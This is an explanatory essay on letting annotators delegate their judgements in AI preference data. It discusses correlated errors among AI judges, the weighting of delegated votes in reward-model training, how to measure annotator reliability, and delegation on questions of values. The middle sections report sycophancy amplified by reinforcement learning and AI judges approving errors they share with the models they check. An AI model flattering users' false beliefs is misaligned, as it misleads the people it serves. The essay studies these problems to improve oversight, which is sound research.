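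*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested two versions of a small model that differed only in the random seed used in training. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The errors of exact copies would presumably be more correlated.

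Choosing models from different companies doesn't necessarily help. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers, and compared them with five small open models. They used RewardBench, a general test of such judgements, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. In the next table, the column for independent errors assumes that all judges in a group are equally accurate.

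| Judges and test | Average accuracy | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy | Majority accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, RewardBench | 92% | 1.4 | 93% | 98% |
| Five small models, RewardBench | 66% | 2.8 | 71% | 78% |
| Three leading models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 1.4 | 68% | 80% |
| Five small models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 2.3 | 69% | 76% |

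On the safety comparisons, a majority vote of the three leading models was less accurate than the models were individually, on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, and at that level even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine somewhat older models from seven families. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That comparison favours people, because the "correct" answer was the one most of 100 annotators had chosen. The human estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it could miss groups of people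 who share a source.

### Checking a model with a similar model

Shared errors are more serious when the delegate resembles the model whose answers it judges. If both learned the same wrong drug dose, the delegate will approve the mistake, and training on that judgement will reinforce it.

Test scores can hide this weakness. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. An AI delegate makes the same mistake as the model on 50 of those and approves all 50 answers. It also approves five of the other 50 wrong answers and rejects nine correct ones. A human expert approves 30 wrong answers and rejects 90 correct ones. The AI delegate is right 93.6% of the time and the expert 88%, so annotators who choose by overall accuracy will pick the AI delegate, even though it approves nearly twice as many wrong answers.

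*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that AI judges favour models like themselves. Nine models marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models they tested are now old, but the strong correlations among leading models in 2026 are consistent with this.

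Delegation could also make this loss of independence hard to notice. The records might show that 100 people took part when one AI system had made nearly all the judgements.

### When the AI system is the better judge

A delegate can share some errors with the model it checks and still be the best judge available. An annotator who guesses about a proof or a chemical reaction is independent of the model but adds no information. An AI system that is right 92% of the time, as the three leading models were on RewardBench, should get about six times the weight of a person who is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the most accurate rule for a panel of one such AI system and four such people is to let the AI system decide alone.

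But the weight an AI system deserves depends on the kind of question. The same models were 71% accurate on the safety dataset, and at that accuracy an AI system deserves only about twice that person's weight. A developer would therefore do better to divide the items between human and AI raters by measured accuracy than to let annotators delegate everything to one system.

Less accurate judges can still be useful if they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to a panel of six leading ones on RewardBench, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%, still below the 93% of the best three models. Human annotators might add different judgements in the same way, but this experiment did not include them.

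Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to measure accuracy and shared errors. If those labels came from similar AI systems, the mistakes the systems share would count as correct answers. The developer would therefore need some labels from experts who had not delegated to an AI system, or from another independent source such as a laboratory test.

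## A preference-data pipeline with delegated judgements, step by step

Nobody appears to have built a system in which annotators delegate their judgements of AI answers, but the necessary parts exist separately as published methods. The pipeline below is a proposal for combining them.

1. A classifier assigns each comparison to a topic, such as chemistry or contract law.
2. For each topic, annotators choose in advance to judge comparisons themselves or to name a delegate.
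3. The software follows every chain of delegations to its final voter and adds up the voting weights. If a chain runs in a circle, it returns the votes to the people in it.
4. The developer sends each comparison only to the final voters for its topic.
5. The developer combines their answers, either by a weighted vote or by weighting each answer when training the reward model.
6. Among the ordinary comparisons, the developer hides some with known answers to check how accurate the final voters are.
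7. Annotators see how their delegates did on these checks and can revoke their delegations.

People delegated too often in the Columbia experiments, so the second step should also offer a skip button. A cap on voting weight would belong in the third step.

### A pool of 100 annotators

Suppose 10 of 100 annotators are chemists who judge chemistry comparisons correctly 70% of the time. The other 90 are right 60% of the time, and everyone errs independently.

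If the delegations spread evenly, each chemist casts ten votes, and the effective number of voters is 100² / (10 × 10²) = 10. If they concentrate, one chemist might hold 60 votes, including those of the other nine chemists, while forty non-chemists cast their own votes. The effective number is then 100² / (60² + 40 × 1²), or about 2.7, even though the developer has asked 41 people instead of ten.

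| Who judges each comparison | People asked | Effective number | Group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 annotators | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| Ten annotators chosen at random | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| Ten chemists with ten votes each | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| One chemist with 60 votes, forty others with one | 41 | 2.7 | 70% |

Asking everyone gives the best result, but few developers would pay for 100 judgements of every comparison. With ten judgements per comparison, delegation to the chemists beats a random panel by 15 percentage points. This advantage on a limited budget is a better argument for delegation than most of the voting literature offers, because voting theorists usually assume that direct votes cost nothing.

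The chemists would be just as accurate with one vote each, since their weights are equal. If the developer counted each of the 41 people once, that group would be right 91% of the time instead of 70%. In this example, delegation helps by identifying whom to ask, and hurts only when it also determines how much each answer counts. A developer could therefore treat delegations as nominations and ignore the weights.

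### Putting the weights into the reward model

A weighted vote gives one label per comparison, and the developer trains the reward model on it as usual. Alternatively, the developer can keep every final voter's answer and weight it in the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

*L* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*w*<sub>*ij*</sub> / *W*<sub>*i*</sub>) ln *P*(*c*<sub>*ij*</sub>)

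Here *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight of final voter *j* on comparison *i*, *W*<sub>*i*</sub> is the total weight of those who answered, and *c*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the response that *j* chose. *P* is the probability of that choice under the Bradley–Terry model given earlier, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Dividing by *W*<sub>*i*</sub> makes every comparison count equally, even if some votes are missing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a similar objective, but weights annotators by how consistently they answer, whereas this pipeline weights them by the votes they hold.

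If a share *q* of the weight is behind response *a*, the loss for that comparison is smallest when

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

Suppose the chemist with 60 votes prefers *a* and the 40 others prefer *b*. A weighted vote records only that *a* won, so training pushes the two scores as far apart as the rest of the data allow. The weighted loss preserves some of the disagreement, because *a*'s score leads by only ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

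It can also create the appearance of agreement. If the forty others skip the question, every vote cast is for *a*, and one chemist's opinion looks unanimous. Some training methods would then treat the label as more reliable. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, used agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference was, which raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 points. Votes held by one person always agree, so a developer would have to measure agreement between people, not votes. Alternatively, the developer could use the chemist's accuracy on the hidden checks. If it is 80%, the chosen response should get 0.8 of the weight and the other 0.2, however many people delegated to the chemist.

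### How one person's mistake spreads

Suppose this chemist believes an outdated guideline on storing solvents is still in force, and always prefers answers that follow it. The forty other voters know the guideline has changed. Before reinforcement learning, the language model follows the old guideline in 20% of its answers.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the optimised model produces each answer with a probability proportional to its earlier probability times e<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's reward score. β is the strength of optimisation, which is greater when the developer penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour less. If outdated answers score *d* higher than current ones that are otherwise equally good, optimisation multiplies the odds of an outdated answer by e<sup>β*d*</sup>. The table shows how often the model would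 follow the old guideline if the reward model fitted the weighted votes exactly.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Chemist holds 60 votes | Chemist capped at 20 votes, the rest discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 11% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.02% |

With a lead of only 0.41, the reward model would predict that people prefer the outdated answer just 60% of the time, but strong optimisation still makes that answer almost universal. With the cap, the chemist no longer outweighs the others, so the outdated answers score lower and optimisation removes them.

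Procaccia, who co-wrote the impossibility theorem discussed earlier, also co-wrote this paper on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. The team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. For 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The experiment did not involve delegation, but any consistent preference in the data could have the same effect. Without delegation, many people have to share a bias before it outweighs the other votes, but a single super-voter may hold enough delegated votes to have that effect alone.

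Accuracy on test questions can hide this danger. Suppose two chemists are each right 80% of the time. One makes occasional mistakes on all kinds of questions, so the reward model still learns the right answers. The other is always wrong about solvents, which make up a fifth of the questions, and always right about everything else. Both would be expected to get 16 out of 20 on a test, but only the second would teach the reward model a false rule. A developer should therefore check which questions a super-voter gets wrong as well as how many.

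### Revoking a delegation after training

Revoking a delegation in the pipeline returns the vote for the next comparison, as it does for the next decision in an election. It does not change the reward model or the language model, which have already been trained on the earlier comparisons.

Suppose 20 people stop delegating to the chemist after a failed check. The chemist now has 40 votes, as many as the 40 others combined. The developer cannot give the 20 people's votes on old comparisons to anyone else, because nobody asked those people for their own judgements. But it can subtract the 20 votes and retrain the reward model, which would then score the outdated and current answers equally.

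The language model might still not recover. If it already followed the old guideline in 65% of its answers and the developer continued training from that version, equal scores would do nothing to lower that share. The developer would have to go back to an earlier version or collect new comparisons that favoured the current guideline.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies usually run this kind of training more than once and keep updating their preference data and reward models. A revoked delegation could therefore take effect in the next round, as long as the developer had recorded whose votes contributed to each label.

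There may be faster methods than full retraining. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a way to remove the influence of chosen comparisons. It first reverses their effect on the reward model by training in the opposite direction, then adjusts the language model to match. This takes less compute because the comparisons to be removed are a small part of the data. A super-voter's judgements might be most of the data on a topic, so removing them would save less compute and leave little to learn from.

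*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes reward models that represent each annotator's preferences separately. All annotators share a small set of scoring functions, and each has personal weights for combining them. When delegations changed, a developer could combine the personal models in new proportions without relearning the shared functions. But the discredited chemist would still have influenced those functions, and the language model would still need another round of training.

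### Questions sent to the wrong expert

Annotators who have delegated a topic never see its comparisons, so they cannot notice when the classifier wrongly assigns a comparison to that topic. People who vote on a political platform can usually see which subject area a proposal is in and object if it is the wrong one.

In the first example of delegation, Chloe, a nurse, cast four votes on a medical question. Suppose the next question is whether two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed. The classifier might file it under medicine because it mentions breathing problems. Chloe would then cast four votes on a chemistry question, although nobody had chosen her to judge chemistry.

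A study of AI agents gives some idea of how often this might happen. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) trained a small language model to choose which specialised agent should answer a query, and it chose correctly 89.4% of the time. Some queries resembled an agent's subject but needed different expertise, such as those on the border between genomics and general biomedical literature. Two general-purpose models, which chose agents by topic alone, often sent these queries to an unsuitable specialist. Their results scored 0.38 and 0.43 lower than the trained router's on a standard measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1.

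Suppose a topic classifier for annotators were also right 89.4% of the time, and ten equally weighted experts judged each comparison. If each expert were right 80% of the time on their own topic and 55% on others, the group would get 98% of correctly sorted comparisons right, but only 62% of missorted ones. Overall accuracy would be about 94%, so sorting mistakes would nearly triple the error rate, from 2% to 6%. The damage could be worse, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar comparisons. The wrong experts would then judge all of them, and the reward model could learn a consistent error.

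The simplest safeguard is to let final voters send back questions that fall outside their topic. A developer could also send borderline questions to the final voters for both topics. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) presents a method that learns from past results where each expert gives good advice, and draws the topic boundaries to match. But someone has to supply those results, and a developer who already knows where each annotator is reliable has less need for delegation.

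### Measuring annotators instead

Developers can estimate each person's reliability from the preference data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) traces the standard method to Dawid and Skene (1979). The method starts with a provisional answer to each question and calculates how often each person agrees with those answers. It then revises the answers by giving reliable people more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

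In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them domain experts. The method estimates how often each annotator chooses the first response, the second or a tie, depending on which of the three is the true preference. The team dropped comparisons that the method classified as ties and gave more weight to those on which reliable annotators agreed.

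They tested the labels with three training methods and two small language models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the new labels raised the win rate against an older GPT-4 model in four of the six combinations. The largest gain was from 43.7% to 46.6%, and the average change was about one percentage point. Part of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful comparisons, since the share counted as ties rose from 12% to 29%. In the combination with the largest gain, just dropping the comparisons annotators felt least confident about raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half the improvement.

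The gain is modest, but the method needs no answer key and no knowledge of colleagues. It has three weaknesses that delegation might avoid:

- **Few judgements:** the annotators with the lowest scores had mostly judged very few comparisons, so their estimates were unstable. Huang and colleagues give each person one overall score, and separate scores for each topic would have even less data behind them.
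- **Two options:** in *REALM* (2026), a related method ranked annotators correctly in all 15 tests. On tasks with more than two options, it estimated the expertise of an annotator with a true value of 0.9 at between 0.81 and 0.99. On a task with two options, as in most preference data, it gave such an annotator only 0.28.
- **Shared mistakes:** if four of five annotators share a misconception about chemistry, the one who knows better will look unreliable.

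*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious the last problem can be. Its method multiplies the difference between two scores by each annotator's trust value before calculating the probability of a choice. A value of zero means the annotator's choices carry no information, and a negative value reverses them. The method learns the trust values along with the reward model.

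In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who tended to choose the worse option, the better version of the method learned the right preferences in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three who tended to choose the worse option, it learned the opposite preferences every time and reversed the reliable annotator's choices. The three were meant to represent adversaries, but people who share a misconception would look the same in the data. Delegation could correct this only if some of the three recognised the reliable annotator's expertise despite disagreeing about the answers.

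### Testing annotators with known answers

Hidden questions with known answers avoid this problem because they do not depend on what most annotators think. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 annotators each judged nine comparisons, two of which had known answers, and could earn a bonus by getting both right. Those who got both right were also more accurate on the other seven.

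Two questions are enough to encourage annotators to be careful, but too few to measure their skill, because someone who guesses will get both right a quarter of the time. Even with 100 questions, the margin of error for an annotator who is right 70% of the time is about nine percentage points. Testing 100 annotators that thoroughly on 20 topics would take 200,000 judgements.

Delegation could greatly reduce the number of judgements needed for testing. If each topic had ten final voters, testing only them would take 20,000 judgements. The developer could then weight these voters by their test results instead of by how many votes they had received. Testing only final voters would miss experts whom nobody had chosen, so it would be sensible to test a few other annotators too.

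### Sending questions to specialists

A developer who already knows who the specialists are can send questions to them directly. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early simulated test of this. A program learned to control simulated bodies from the feedback of four artificial teachers, each reliable in a different range of situations. When the program always asked the teacher with the most expertise instead of a random one, its average reward rose from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a balancing task. Each average covers only five runs, and the balancing results varied widely.

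The program had exact values for each teacher's expertise, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say would not be feasible with real people. Later researchers have tried to estimate expertise from data. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues train a reward model that also estimates how each annotator's expertise changes with the situation. Their main experiments assume that no annotator is systematically wrong, and they use a set of trusted labels to choose the final model.

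Freedman and other researchers later suggested delegating feedback rights. Delegation is another way to supply the missing information about expertise, since annotators would choose the specialists themselves. Neither the simulation nor the methods for estimating reliability can show whether they would choose well.

### Dividing the work between people and AI systems

A developer can also choose between human and AI judges for each question. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI system searched the web and decided whether each sentence was accurate. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. They kept its judgement when confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences.

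| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |
| AI system, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI system had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI system 60.5%. The combination may look slightly better than it is, because the team chose the 62% threshold from those that worked best on the same sentences. Showing people the AI system's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made them copy its mistakes. Even the evidence stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

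Later studies found less benefit on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI system's accuracy. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

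None of the methods for choosing between them came close to that figure. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human and AI judges. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

Delegation would face the same difficulty. Someone in the group may know the answer, but that helps only if the developer or the other annotators can tell who that is. Delegating by topic is also less precise than choosing a judge for each question. If an annotator delegated all medical questions to an AI system, the system would also judge the ones where it was uncertain and people did better.

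### When colleagues could know more than the data

Delegation has to beat these alternatives as well as a plain majority vote. People's choices of delegates may provide too little information about competence for that. In the six experiments among acquaintances, the rank correlation between competence and attracting delegations was only 0.17.

Suppose annotators' true competence averages 70% and typically varies by ten percentage points. A single test question would then have a correlation of about 0.22 with competence, and eight questions about 0.53. Correcting for the noise in the experiments' eight-question tests raises the correlation of 0.17 to about 0.32, roughly what two test questions would achieve. The calculation is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation and assumes a value for how much competence varies. But it suggests that a developer who can write even ten good test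 questions on a topic should rely on those instead of delegation.

Peer knowledge could still do better in a few situations. Some topics, such as interactions between two particular drugs, are too narrow for a test, but colleagues may remember who has worked on them. On other questions, nobody outside the team knows the answer, or most annotators share a mistake that would distort any estimate based on agreement. A newcomer may have judged too few comparisons to have a score, but former colleagues may know them well. In these cases, though, the annotators must have seen each other's work.

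### An experiment that would decide it

Existing preference data cannot show whether topic-by-topic delegation makes human feedback more accurate. MultiPref records annotators' expertise, but nobody asked them whom they would trust. Researchers would need to collect new data. The six experiments among acquaintances have a good design to start from, because everyone delegated first and then answered all the questions anyway.

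The new experiment could use eight groups of 25 annotators, four made up of people who have worked together for at least several months and four of strangers who see only short profiles of each other. Each group would judge its own set of 165 comparisons, 33 in each of five topics, such as medicine, chemistry, contract law, programming and history. That makes 1,320 comparisons and 33,000 judgements, slightly fewer than Shi and colleagues collected.

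Every comparison would need a correct answer from outside specialists, a calculation or a laboratory result. The study would leave questions of tone or values to a different study. Before seeing the comparisons, annotators would name a delegate for each topic or keep it for themselves, and say whether they would rather skip it than judge it. They would also answer ten test questions per topic. Everyone would then judge every comparison, including those on topics they had delegated, so delegating would not save any work. Everyone would also earn a bonus for correct answers, so delegators would still have a reason to try.

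The researchers could then compare different methods using the same judgements. To keep the cost equal, each method would use seven people's answers to each comparison:

| Method | Which seven people | How their answers count |
|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | Chosen at random | Equally |
| Skipping | Chosen at random from those who would not skip | Equally |
| Delegation | The final voters with the most votes | By votes held |
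| Nomination | The final voters with the most votes | Equally |
| Estimated reliability | The most reliable on other comparisons, judged by agreement | By estimated reliability |
| Test scores | The highest scorers on the topic's test questions | By score |

If two methods disagreed on 15% of comparisons, about 1,300 independent decisions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. Decisions by the same group on the same topic are not fully independent because they depend on the same delegations, so about 1,300 is a minimum.

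Delegation would be worth adopting if it beat both test scores and estimated reliability by at least three points. If nomination did at least as well as delegation, developers should use delegations to choose annotators and ignore the weights. If delegation beat direct voting but not test scores, they should write more test questions. Comparing groups of colleagues with groups of strangers with profiles would show whether acquaintance matters. If colleagues chose no better, there would be little reason to use peer knowledge.

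A second stage would test what happens after training. The researchers would collect about 10,000 new comparisons with delegation and another 10,000 with the best alternative method, then train a reward model on each set. A language model would write 1, 4, 16 or 64 answers to each new question, and each reward model would pick the best. Outside specialists would check the chosen answers for errors, especially on topics where one person had held many votes. If those errors became more common as the number of answers grew, the reward model would be amplifying mistakes that a count of correct labels could miss.

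## Delegating judgements about values, and keeping topics consistent

The experiment just described would leave out questions of tone and values, because nobody can check those votes against a correct answer. But annotators often have to decide whether a joke is offensive, whether a refusal is too cautious, or whether an answer treats both sides of a dispute fairly. Delegation can't make these judgements more accurate in the sense used so far, so its usefulness depends on why the developer is asking for them.

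### Three reasons for asking an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it wants to know, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority role, they have some right to decide because they represent the public, even if the developer disagrees. The examples in the table are also Coyne's.

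| Role | A suitable question | Whom to choose as annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developer would |
| Evidence about facts | Is the model right about a medication dose? | People with expertise |
| Evidence about opinions | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | A representative group, or people who know what others think |
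| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative group |

Coyne does not discuss annotators who delegate to each other, but the roles lead to quite different conclusions about them.

In the extension role, the correct answer is whatever the developer would have said. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a rough threshold for hiring annotators. The earlier results about delegation apply here if competence means agreement with the developer. But annotators have little need to delegate, because the developer can write as many test questions as it likes, and an annotator who is stuck can ask the developer, as InstructGPT's annotators did in a shared chat room.

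The theorems and experiments in earlier sections cover evidence about facts. Delegation can ruin evidence about opinions, even though such evidence looks similar to evidence about facts.

### How delegation miscounts opinions

Suppose a developer asks ten people, chosen to represent a community, which of two responses is more acceptable. Both quote a song that contains a slur, which response A leaves out and response B spells out. Six people prefer A and four prefer B. Two of the six then delegate their votes to a linguist in the group, who knows the history of the word and prefers B. The tally is now four votes for A and six for B.

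The developer wanted to know what the group thinks, and six of the ten still prefer A, though the linguist may know more about the word than anyone else. If the developer used these votes in the weighted loss described earlier, the reward model would learn to score B 0.41 higher than A, when it should score B 0.41 lower.

A larger group would not correct the error. Suppose 60% of a community prefer A, and 40% of the members on each side delegate their votes. If only 30% of the delegated votes go to people who prefer A, then A gets 48% of the vote, whatever the size of the community.

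Even if delegates were just as likely as anyone else to prefer A, the estimate would become less reliable as votes concentrated. The standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 equal votes, but about 15 with an effective number of 10 votes.

The tally would be roughly right if people delegated only to those who shared their opinions, but Pirate Party members had agreed with their delegates just 61% of the time before delegating to them. *Who won?* (2022) points out that people often agree with someone on most political issues but disagree on a few controversial ones. It suggests telling delegators who holds their vote and letting them vote directly instead. A developer surveying opinions might as well ask everyone directly from the start, since people need no expertise to know what offends them.

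Delegation makes sense again if the developer asks people what their community prefers instead of what they prefer themselves. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at detecting what a community thinks. The question "What share of people here would prefer A?" has a correct answer, which the developer can check with a survey, and someone who has no idea can sensibly delegate to someone who knows the community well. The linguist might answer 60% while personally preferring B.

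### Passing on the right to decide

In the authority role, the same delegations are no longer a miscount, because people who have a right to decide may want someone else to do it for them. The two who chose the linguist have little reason to object if B wins. Coyne lists consent among the grounds on which philosophers think one person can have authority over another.

However, Coyne bases the authority of annotators mainly on their being a random or representative sample of the population, a sort of "mini-legislature", whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. Delegation can make such a sample unrepresentative. Suppose half of a panel of 100 are under 45, and 30 of these younger members delegate to older ones. The older half then casts 80 of the 100 votes. The 30 agreed to this, but the younger people outside the panel, whom they were there to represent, did not. Jurors, who are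 in a similar position, may persuade one another but cannot hand over their votes.

This objection is weaker if everyone affected can take part, because people would then be giving away only their own say. Conitzer and colleagues suggest an arrangement like this, in which stakeholders could delegate their feedback rights.

Delegation could also help a developer avoid blame. Coyne warns about companies that appear to share responsibility with annotators while keeping most of the control. With delegation, the developer would still choose the topics, the instructions and any cap on votes, so it could not fairly present the result as the community's decision.

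Many comparisons mix the roles. An annotator who picks the better of two medical answers may be judging accuracy, tone and offensiveness at once. Someone who delegates to a nurse because the nurse knows about drug doses also gives up their say on tone. Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, and a developer who allows delegation has an extra reason to follow this advice. The developer could ask annotators which answer is more accurate and which is more considerate, and accept delegated votes only on accuracy. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone, which Coyne leaves open.

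### When delegates contradict each other

Separate questions bring a new difficulty, because different delegates may give answers that cannot all be right. Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, analyse this using statements with logical links between them. In one of their cases, the first two of three statements together imply the third. For example:

1. This message asks for medical advice.
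2. The model should refer every request for medical advice to a doctor.
3. The model should refer this message to a doctor.

Ana delegates the first statement to Ben, the second to Chloe and the third to David.

| Person | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| David | No | No | No |
| Ana, through her delegates | Yes | Yes | No |

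Each delegate's opinions are consistent, but Ana's ballot contradicts itself.

Direct voting can have the same problem. If David answered yes to all three statements, a majority of the three delegates would accept the first two and reject the third, without any delegation. But delegation can also produce contradictions where direct voting cannot. Suppose the five annotators from the first example vote on two rules for an AI system:

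- **Safety rule:** warn anyone in danger, even if this reveals something a user said in confidence.
- **Privacy rule:** never reveal what a user said in confidence.

Nobody can consistently accept both the safety rule and the privacy rule. Chloe accepts only the safety rule and David only the privacy rule. Ana, Ben and Esra delegate safety questions to Chloe and privacy questions to David, so each rule passes by four votes to one. If everyone voted directly and consistently, each person could support at most one rule. The two rules would then get at most five votes in total, one fewer than the six needed to pass both.

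The contradiction might be hard to see in preference data. The developer's classifier could label one comparison as safety and a very similar one as privacy, and the reward model would learn to favour a warning in the first and silence in the second. The AI system's behaviour in a new case would then depend on which comparison the case resembled more.

Delegation can also make an annotator's rankings inconsistent. In *Pairwise Liquid Democracy*, Brill and Talmon (2018) study voters who rank some of the options themselves and delegate the remaining comparisons to several people. Suppose an annotator delegates three comparisons to three people, who respectively prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three answers. A reward model gives each response a single score, and if the comparisons have equal weight, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the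 delegated votes provide no information about which response is best.

Jain, Sornat and Talmon show in *Preserving Consistency for Liquid Knapsack Voting* that delegation can produce inconsistent ballots when voters have to keep within a budget. If one delegate approves a park that would use 60% of the money and another approves a cycle lane that would also use 60%, the voter's ballot exceeds the budget. For an AI system, the budget could be the length of an answer, which might be exceeded if a medical delegate and a legal delegate each insist on a long warning.

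### Repairing inconsistent votes

Delegators could watch how their delegates vote and change their delegations whenever the answers conflict, but Christoff and Grossi consider this highly unrealistic. They propose that people start with consistent opinions of their own and copy their delegates' answers only if those answers are consistent with each other. Ana's three delegates contradict each other, so she would keep her own answers. If delegates have also delegated, the software repeats the copying until no answers change. Christoff and Grossi prove that the answers eventually stop changing if the people in every circle of delegations start with the same opinion on the question they delegated.

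This prevents contradictory ballots, though the group's result can still be contradictory, as it can under direct voting. It also requires everyone to judge every question first, which removes one of the main reasons to delegate.

Colley and Grandi (2022), in *Preserving Consistency in Multi-Issue Liquid Democracy*, consider two other repairs: ignoring the delegations that cause the inconsistency, or changing some of the final votes. Making as few changes as possible is an NP-complete problem, so they ask voters which of their delegated questions have priority, which lets their algorithms find consistent votes quickly. If Ana put the third statement last, for example, the software could accept Ben's and Chloe's answers and change David's to yes. If she put it first and the second statement last, the software could keep David's no and Ben's yes, and overrule Chloe. The software may overrule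 a correct answer, because Ana's priorities show which answers she cares about most, not which are right.

No voting rule solves the problem completely. Christoff and Grossi show that a known impossibility result also holds with delegation, provided the logical links between questions are close enough. If a rule settles each question using only the votes on that question, always follows a unanimous vote and never produces contradictory decisions, it must be oligarchic, meaning that it reaches a decision only when every member of some fixed group agrees. The group might be a single person, who then decides everything, or the whole electorate, in which case anyone can block a decision.

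Topic-by-topic delegation depends on the first of these conditions, so a developer who wants consistent rules will have to relax it. The developer could ask the same delegates to vote on the safety and privacy rules as a package, or have everyone vote directly on the cases where the two rules conflict.

### Passing votes between values instead of people

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a related method with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three requests to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent whose 10-year-old refuses to do homework asks how to make the child behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

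GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer, then turned the replies into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when making a choice. One participant's card included helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. When people began with a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about the reasons behind it. In all, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

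GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The team used PageRank to find the leading values. PageRank passes support along the arrows, so if some participants consider A wiser than B, and others consider D wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D. Support moves much as votes do along a chain of delegations, but it ends at a value instead of a person.

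About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The second figure supports a narrower claim than the paper's abstract suggests, because participants judged their value's position relative to two neighbouring values, not the whole graph.

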